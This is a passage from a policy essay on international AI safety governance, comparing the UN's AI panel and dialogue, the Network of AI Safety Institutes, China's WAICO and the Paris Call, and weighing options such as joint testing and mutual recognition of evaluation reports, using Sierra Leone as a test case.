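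Later that month Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, was blunter at a summit in New Delhi: "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He argued that AI policy must be local because it has to suit particular people. He said international efforts are either symbolic or take away countries' self-determination, and that focusing on speculative risks protects large companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He named the Dialogue as one of the forums that keep up "a general atmosphere of fear".

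This argument is partly reasonable, because the UN produces many declarations that nobody acts on, and a poor country could waste its few officials' time on them. But it is much stronger against common rules than against common tests. Brazil could use the same hacking test as Britain and still set its own pass mark or ignore the result. The American government evidently sees the difference, because it still belongs to the Network. In the same speech, Kratsios announced an American initiative on standards for AI agents and said that the United States was setting the "gold standard" for AI.

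American opposition has also been only partial. The US government sent an adviser from Kratsios's office to speak in Geneva, and it hasn't stopped two Americans from serving on the Panel. But most of the world's leading closed models come from American companies, and as long as the US government rejects a UN role, no UN body is likely to get access to them before release.

### Beijing says yes

China calls the UN the "main channel" for governing AI and has voted accordingly. It sponsored the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on building AI capacity and, with Zambia, leads a Group of Friends on the subject. The BRICS leaders, including China's, also want the UN at the centre of AI governance.

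At the UN, Chinese diplomats talk mainly about development. After the February vote, China's representative asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". In Geneva, China's ambassador spoke about narrowing the gaps between countries, according to *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

China has given up very little by offering this support. The new bodies can't test Chinese models, demand data from Chinese companies or comment on the military use of AI. China also has plenty of potential allies in the General Assembly, where more than 130 of the 193 members belong to the G77. Agreeing to let an international team test a Chinese model and publish the results would be better evidence of its commitment, but no one at the UN has formally asked it to do so.

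Developing countries have their own reasons for preferring the UN, where they have a vote, and those reasons would hold even if China had no interest in the subject. Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China in February, regretted that anyone had called a vote and asked for frameworks that guarantee developing countries a fair part in governing AI.

### Guterres in Shanghai and Bridgetown

Guterres's attendance at the WAICO signing in July gave China good publicity and may have reassured governments that worried about appearing to take sides. Nine more countries have signed since, though no one has shown that he influenced any of them.

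His presence had no legal effect. A separate organisation joins the UN system through a formal agreement that the General Assembly must approve, and WAICO has none. He also didn't endorse WAICO as a tester of models, since it doesn't test any. Chinese officials can accurately say that the head of the UN came to the ceremony, but not that the UN's 193 members approved of WAICO. His attendance may have strengthened the belief that WAICO is legitimate, which political theorists distinguish from giving it more right to anyone's deference.

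Guterres made a larger appeal on 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown hosted by Barbados and the UN. He called on governments to develop "within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He suggested they could start by agreeing on shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he asked the Security Council for "common methods to evaluate and verify risks", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

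This is close to what the Network does, with every country included. But a Secretary-General can only ask governments for the framework, and they haven't given anyone a mandate to write it. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes, and governments had not yet chosen his successor when he spoke. His deadline does suit the UN calendar, because the second Dialogue and the opening of the Assembly session that will review the Compact both fall within the year.

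The summit's own call to action had a different emphasis, urging governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said every country should have the chance to "build, test and use AI on its own terms". A common testing regime would help with that only if it let small states run tests themselves.

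### Judged by the same standards as the Network

The UN is far ahead in giving countries a voice. The 118 countries that had joined none of the earlier AI initiatives can all attend the Dialogue, and several participants in the Brookings discussion thought Geneva was the first real opportunity for Global South governments to shape how the world governs AI. But the opportunity was small. If the 163 delegations had split the 16 hours of meetings equally, each would have had less than six minutes, even if nobody else had spoken. There was also no test to discuss, so no delegation had a say over one.

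The UN also does fairly well on procedure. It published its rules for choosing the Panel and let anyone apply, and it requires its donors to be public. Germany, Japan, Spain and the philanthropic Omidyar Network Fund supported the Panel's work. Their money could raise suspicions too, since Japan belongs to the testing Network, but outsiders know about it.

The Panel's claim to legitimacy also has weaknesses. Ukraine abstained in February because it believed the Russian expert had close ties to state institutions. Britain urged the Panel to agree on and publish how it would use evidence and handle disagreements. The preliminary report describes a "broad consensus" that not every member endorses in full, but its account of the drafting doesn't explain how members settled their differences. Within days, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues argued that the report did not establish the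 Panel's independence (Tanner and colleagues list their article).

The UN has much less to offer on results. A ministry that has built an open-weight model into its public services can learn from the Panel that tests are unreliable, that safeguards are often weaker in less common languages, and that it should test the whole system, but it can't learn whether that model is safe. The Network's members at least publish findings about named models.

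Cooperation would not give either body all the strengths of the other. If the Panel praised the Network's methods, governments might trust those methods more, but governments would still have had no part in writing them. And if people came to believe that the UN simply approved whatever the Network, or China, wanted, the Panel would lose the trust that gives its opinion value.

### Is the UN too slow?

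Testing methods go out of date quickly. In its July report, the Panel cited a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems could finish doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would become three to eight times as long between annual reports. A test the Panel recommended in one report could be too easy by the next.

The Panel has been faster than this suggests. It wrote its preliminary report in about three months, with more than 60 online meetings, and it can publish a brief at any time. The long delay came earlier, while governments argued over the terms and chose the members. The first report came just over 21 months after the promise in the Compact. The Network took 20 months from its first meeting to publish its first formal guidance, which also came out in July 2026.

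But the Network did much more in that time, including three joint testing exercises. So the UN is probably too slow to keep a test of frontier models up to date, but quick enough to review the principles behind one.

### Does it have the skill, and can it keep secrets?

The Panel has distinguished scientists but no testing laboratory of its own. The Assembly asked for secretariat support "within existing resources", topped up by donations. That funding can pay for editors and meetings, but not for the engineers and computing power needed to test frontier models.

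The UN could be useful without running tests itself. In January the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed that the Dialogue work with the Panel towards a common framework for evaluating frontier models. The Geneva session didn't produce one, and the Panel would have to be careful not to prescribe policy. But Bengio and his colleagues are well qualified to judge whether an evaluation method is sound. One speaker in the Brookings discussion thought an even lighter role was the most plausible, in which the UN would coordinate existing institutions.

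Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. The resolution has no arrangements for protecting classified material or trade secrets, and a developer would be reluctant to show an unreleased model to 40 experts from 37 countries. The Panel noted that some methods of checking a model's honesty require access to its internal workings, which only trusted evaluators are likely to get for closed models.

International bodies can learn to keep secrets. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which reports to the UN, has handled confidential information about its members' nuclear sites for decades, under detailed agreements with each government. These agreements took years to negotiate, and the United States accepted them. No comparable arrangement is in sight for AI, so for now a UN body would have to leave pre-release tests to others and work with published methods and open-weight models.

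### Would countries vote in blocs?

Critics of a UN role also fear that politics would distort the science. For example, a majority of governments could ask for tests of whether a model respects national values, and some of them would use those tests to justify censorship. The UN tax talks show how sharply rich and poor countries can divide when money is at stake.

In the vote on the Panel, by contrast, the United States was the only Network member to vote no. Japan, South Korea and most of Europe did not follow it. So far, the division at the UN on AI is between the United States and almost everyone else. That might change if the Assembly voted on something with consequences, such as a pass mark that kept some countries' models off the market.

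The Panel has some protection from this kind of politics. Governments approved the list of members but don't edit the reports, and the Panel had full discretion over what went into the first one. The consultations in 2027 will have less protection because governments will be negotiating. They may be more likely to produce a bland result than a biased one. If the United States objects to any mention of common tests and other governments want its agreement, the easiest solution will be to leave testing out.

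Even the Panel depends on governments. Its members' terms run until February 2029, but the Assembly could change the Panel's mandate or decline to continue it at the review that begins in the autumn of 2027. The Panel's first comprehensive report will come out shortly before that review. If it frankly compares American and Chinese test methods, it would probably annoy some of the governments that are about to decide the Panel's future.

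## What could change short of full Chinese membership?

China's absence from the Network and the absence of countries such as Sierra Leone, Brazil and Nigeria are separate complaints that need separate remedies. Admitting China would not give those countries a say over the Network's tests, and admitting them instead would still leave out Chinese testers. In 2024, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* also treated relations with China and the inclusion of other developing countries as two challenges.

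A remedy for one complaint can even make the other worse. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, by Adan, Guest and Araujo, proposed three tiers of membership shortly before the Network first met. Countries with established institutes would be voting core members. Countries new to the subject would be associates, who could join working groups but not vote. Other governments, companies and experts could be observers. China would take part only through particular scientists or institutions, as associates or observers.

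*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) suggests almost the reverse for the AI summits. Countries would qualify for the core track by criteria such as AI capability and legal authority over leading developers, which China easily meets. The host or the core countries would invite most developing countries to a second track on AI in the public interest.

Sierra Leone is a good test case for the possible designs. It is outside the Network and, according to SESEC's list, was not among WAICO's first 37 signatories. Suppose its health ministry wants to use a Chinese open-weight model to answer patients' questions in Krio, the country's most widely spoken language. The ministry would need to know whether the model's medical advice is sound and whether the model would help a criminal break into hospital computers.

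### More members from the Global South

The founders seem to have expected the Network to grow. Adan and colleagues noticed that the announcement of the San Francisco meeting called the ten "initial" members. They argued that a wider Network would have more people, money and legitimacy, and a better chance of spotting risks the founders had overlooked. They suggested a joint fund so that poorer members could take part in working groups.

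The proposed tiers would still leave Sierra Leone without a vote. Even Kenya might not have qualified as a core member, since *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) contrasts it with members that had already set up institutes. Britain and the United States would probably hold the permanent posts in the secretariat, with one to three other core members rotating through. A Sierra Leonean official could fairly object that the country would be given work but no say in decisions.

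A seat would be more useful if it came with a say over what to test. According to UK AISI, the Network's members have not settled which measurements to prioritise when money and staff are short. Kenya contributed fraud tasks to the last joint exercise, and Sierra Leone could similarly argue for tests of medical advice in Krio. New members could also specialise in risks that matter at home, so they wouldn't have to copy everything UK AISI does.

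This would be fairly cheap. If the Network paid for four evaluators in each of ten new member countries, at $100,000 a person, it would spend $4 million a year, excluding computing and travel. That is about 6% of the British institute's original annual budget. Finding experienced people would be harder than finding the money. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* warned that the many AI forums already compete for a small group of government experts.

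A regional institute could let more countries share those experts. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* proposes one for Africa, which would test models, train officials and represent African priorities in international discussions. The institute would suit a country that can't afford its own testers, but Sierra Leone would have to persuade dozens of other governments before its request reached the Network.

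Wide membership would probably slow the work too, because more governments would comment on every draft. The Network could limit the delay by letting all members vote once a year on which risks to test and having small groups write the tests.

Joining might also look like taking sides. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a study of international AI bodies, classifies the Network as "values-gated" and WAICO as open to all. On its scale of membership breadth, where 0 is a club and 1 is a universal body, the Network scores 0.25 and the Bletchley summit scores 0.6.

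A test of shared values can be applied loosely. The Global Partnership on AI, which bases its work on the OECD's AI principles, wants to expand "on the basis of shared values" and has just welcomed Saudi Arabia, according to *GPAI Council Meeting in New Delhi, India* (2026). By that standard, Brazil and South Africa would almost certainly qualify.

### Observer status or joint tests for China

Adan and colleagues preferred to invite particular Chinese institutions rather than the government, because the United States and its allies might not accept Chinese officials. They saw temporary working groups as a way to try out new participants.

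Before CnAISDA existed, IAPS recommended different Chinese bodies for different tasks: CAICT for evaluations, the Shanghai AI Laboratory for technical research, the committee TC260 for standards and Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance for diplomacy. An invitation could now go to CnAISDA, but a working group on tests would still need people from the institutions that run the tests.

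The Network would risk little by letting Chinese observers into some of its meetings, because much of what Thurnherr would share with all members by default is public anyway. But members might save their frank remarks for the closed sessions on dangerous abilities, in which case the observers would learn little.

The stronger objection is that observer status could benefit China without changing what it or its developers do. Chinese diplomats could tell other governments that China belonged to the world's main testing network. FATF, the anti-money-laundering body, asked China to commit to its recommendations before making it an observer. The Network could similarly first ask a Chinese institute to publish one of its tests in full and let members repeat it.

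A joint test would be more useful to Sierra Leone than observer status. Institutes in London and Shanghai could download the same open-weight model and each choose half the tasks. Each would run all the tasks and grade a sample of the other's results. They would publish their disagreements as well as their scores. The model and the British testing software are free, so the main costs would be staff time and computing power.

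Agreement between testers with opposite loyalties is strong evidence. In the earlier example, one in five models was unsafe, and a ministry suspected a Western tester of wrongly flagging half of all safe Chinese models. A warning from that tester left the ministry with a 31% chance that the model was unsafe. Suppose it also thinks that a Chinese tester would flag only 60% of unsafe Chinese models, and 10% of safe ones. If both testers flag the model independently, the chance rises to 73%:

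(0.2 × 0.9 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.73

If only the Western tester flags it, the chance falls to about 17%. This calculation assumes that the two testers' errors are independent. If both used the same faulty questions, their agreement would be much weaker evidence.

Joint tests don't need the whole Network's approval. Singapore has already worked with BAAI on red-teaming, and Britain could do something similar with the Shanghai laboratory even if Washington opposed giving China observer status. American export restrictions on BAAI would still complicate work with it.

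CnAISDA appears open to such work. In a document it circulated at its 2025 launch, which Singer and colleagues reproduce, it puts the UN at the centre of AI governance but gives national safety institutes an active role in sharing good practice. It also asks leading AI countries to help others through safety testing platforms. CnAISDA's position doesn't commit the Chinese government.

### Bridges that already exist

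Chinese and Western scientists already work together in two places without waiting for their governments to settle who belongs to what.

One option short of full membership is the Singapore Consensus, whose steering committee includes Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Brian Tse. The first edition, in 2025, covered how to assess risks, build trustworthy systems and keep control of them after release. Singapore is a natural host because it belongs to the Network and has working contacts with Chinese testers.

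The other is the International AI Safety Report, which Britain launched. According to Singer and colleagues, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sat on the expert advisory panel for the 2025 edition, Zhang Ya-Qin was a senior adviser, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI helped write it. Britain could therefore lead the project without excluding Chinese experts.

The summit proposal from Velasco and colleagues is itself a small example of cooperation between Chinese and Western researchers. Its co-authors include Xue, Zeng, Tse and Ng, as well as researchers from Google DeepMind and Oxford. According to the paper, not every author agrees with every recommendation.

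These projects are cheap and carry little security risk, because participants mostly discuss published research. They can also continue when relations between governments are bad. But a scientist who signs a text in Singapore can't make a Chinese developer submit a model for testing or an American institute accept the result.

Sierra Leone's health ministry could learn from either report which kinds of test to distrust, but not whether its chosen model gives dangerous advice in Krio. The ministry could influence the text only if the organisers invited one of its experts, and governments have no vote on either report.

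Singapore could go further by hosting joint tests. It could run the tasks itself and ask Chinese and American graders to mark the same answers without knowing which company made the model. That would cost more than a conference and carry diplomatic risks. Network members might share fewer secrets with a country that brought Chinese testers into its laboratory, and Beijing might suspect the laboratory of passing on what it learned. Kenya, which belongs to both organisations, could at least carry proposals between them.

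### Accepting test reports from either side

China's 2025 action plan, Costa Rica and António Guterres have all called for some form of mutual recognition. The hard part is deciding exactly what governments would recognise.

Sierra Leone could accept a report from London or Shanghai as a sound measurement without accepting the tester's view of what is safe. CSIS compares common definitions to a measuring stick, on which each country picks its own point based on how much risk it will tolerate. Adan and colleagues similarly thought the Network should let others decide how much risk is acceptable, because that is a question of values. Separating measurement from that decision would also let governments recognise results on cyberattacks without agreeing about political censorship.

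The rules for such reports could start from what the Network's members already agree on. According to UK AISI, evaluators should state a test's purpose, make it repeatable, report each test separately, give the uncertainty in their results and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. Members think templates could help, but disagree about how flexible they should be. A fairly strict template would make recognition easier, since a ministry with two officials can't spend a month working out whether two reports measure the same thing.

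Someone would also have to check that the reports were honest. A second institute could do this by regrading a random sample of answers. If it regraded 100 and passed 80, the true pass rate would very probably lie within about eight percentage points of 80%. A sample of that size could expose gaps as large as some of those between human and automated graders in the Network's last exercise.

This design would give the health ministry more to rely on than the others. The ministry could use a sound report from any tester, in the Network or not, without building its own laboratory. But even a fully trustworthy report on English medical questions would show little about how well a system answers in Krio, and developers have no strong reason to pay for tests in the languages of small markets.

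Recognition would not give Sierra Leone a say in the rules either. If the Network's members and China wrote the reporting rules between them, other countries would again receive rules they had no part in writing. Detailed requirements might also shut out testers in poorer countries who lack the resources for the extra work.

The system would not cover most sensitive tests, such as those of unreleased models, because outsiders can't check them. Adan and colleagues thought some national-security methods should be shared only among countries that already share intelligence, which would exclude some of the Network's members.

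### A United Nations review of the Network's methods

The UN has wide membership and the Network has testers, so several researchers have proposed linking them. Adan and colleagues wanted the Network to bring technical skill and speed to UN-led work and gain legitimacy in return. Velasco and colleagues recommended regular contact between the UN and the summits for much the same reason. A Carnegie Endowment (2024) paper on scientific assessments of AI risk listed ways to connect the International AI Safety Report with a UN process, including shared advisers, joint events and observer status in each other's bodies.

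None of these links amounts to UN endorsement of a test, which would be difficult because the UN's scientific panel may review methods but not prescribe them. The Network could send its published guidance to the panel, which could then explain in a brief which parts the evidence supports. Governments could discuss the brief at the UN's AI meeting in May 2027. To endorse the guidance formally, they would have to negotiate a text, and the United States would probably object.

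A review would help a minister in Freetown who wanted to use the Network's methods but worried about seeming to side with Washington, because the minister could cite a panel with Chinese, American and African members. Sierra Leone could also comment on the brief as a UN member, although by then the Network would have done most of the work. The minister still wouldn't have a result for the model in question.

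The Carnegie Endowment paper warned that close ties could slow down or compromise the independent report and make the UN process less inclusive. The same could happen to the Network if it waited for a UN opinion before changing its methods. Thurnherr also warned that shared methods in general could lead institutes to all make the same mistake. A UN endorsement would make this more likely, because governments find it embarrassing to abandon methods they have just endorsed. A review that the panel updates every year would be safer than a permanent endorsement.

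### How the designs compare

| Design | Voice for Sierra Leone | Procedure | Results it could use | Sensitive material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More Global South members | High with a vote and paid staff, low as an associate | Officials can question the tests from inside | Tests on more risks and in more languages | Some added risk of leaks, so some sessions stay closed |
| Chinese observers or joint tests | None | Testers with different loyalties check each other | Joint findings on open-weight models | Low risk if they use published methods |
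| A bridging state or report | Only through invited experts | Scientists discuss the evidence openly | General findings, unless the bridge also runs tests | Very low risk |
| Mutual recognition of reports | None unless it helps write the rules | Others can check and repeat the work | Findings from any tester that meets the rules | Tests of unreleased models mostly left out |
| UN review of methods | Some, through UN meetings | Outside experts review the Network's work | No findings on particular models | Low risk, since reviewers see published methods |

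Sierra Leone would need membership to have real influence over what gets tested, and recognition to get a steady supply of results it could check. The two would work well together because the new members could help write the reporting rules. The Network could begin both without Beijing's consent, and would need Chinese testers to accept the rules only when it wanted recognition to be mutual.

Chinese observers would do the least for Sierra Leone. They might make the Network look less like a bloc, but a government that wanted its own seat would see China get one first.

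### What governments would sign in November

Washington could refuse any of these designs, and Beijing could refuse most of them. CSIS presented the Network in 2024 as a way to extend American leadership over safety practices that mainly affect American companies. More voting members would dilute that leadership. Beijing has little reason to accept a lesser role in someone else's network now that it hosts its own organisation. The Network has no published admission rules, so outsiders can't tell whether one member could block a change that the other nine wanted.

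Some governments are willing to accept something close to the groundwork that mutual recognition would need. Signatories of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French president Emmanuel Macron organised on 9 November 2026, recognise that the Network could help make test methods and results easier to compare and more accessible to countries in different regions. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, according to the text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

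The promise on outside testing is weaker. Developers agree to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only in line with existing practices and arrangements. A company could keep that promise without changing anything. The text sets no deadline and doesn't name anyone to run or pay for the repository. It also gives priority to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI, so medical advice in Krio would be a lower priority.

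The list of signatories has changed since the meeting. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Anadolu Ajansı reported in *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* that the declaration stayed open to new signatories, which probably explains the additions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed too.

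The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign the agreement. Stanciuc reported that China, Google and Meta did not sign it either. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the agreement lacked effective enforcement.

Of the nine countries on the Dutch list, four belong to the Network and none was among WAICO's first 37 signatories, so the Paris Call hasn't brought the two groups together. But it does include Sierra Leone, which belongs to neither, and its signatories agreed on public test reports without first settling whether China should join the Network. If they build the repository, Sierra Leone's health ministry will be able to read those reports, though it will still have to find someone to test the model in Krio.
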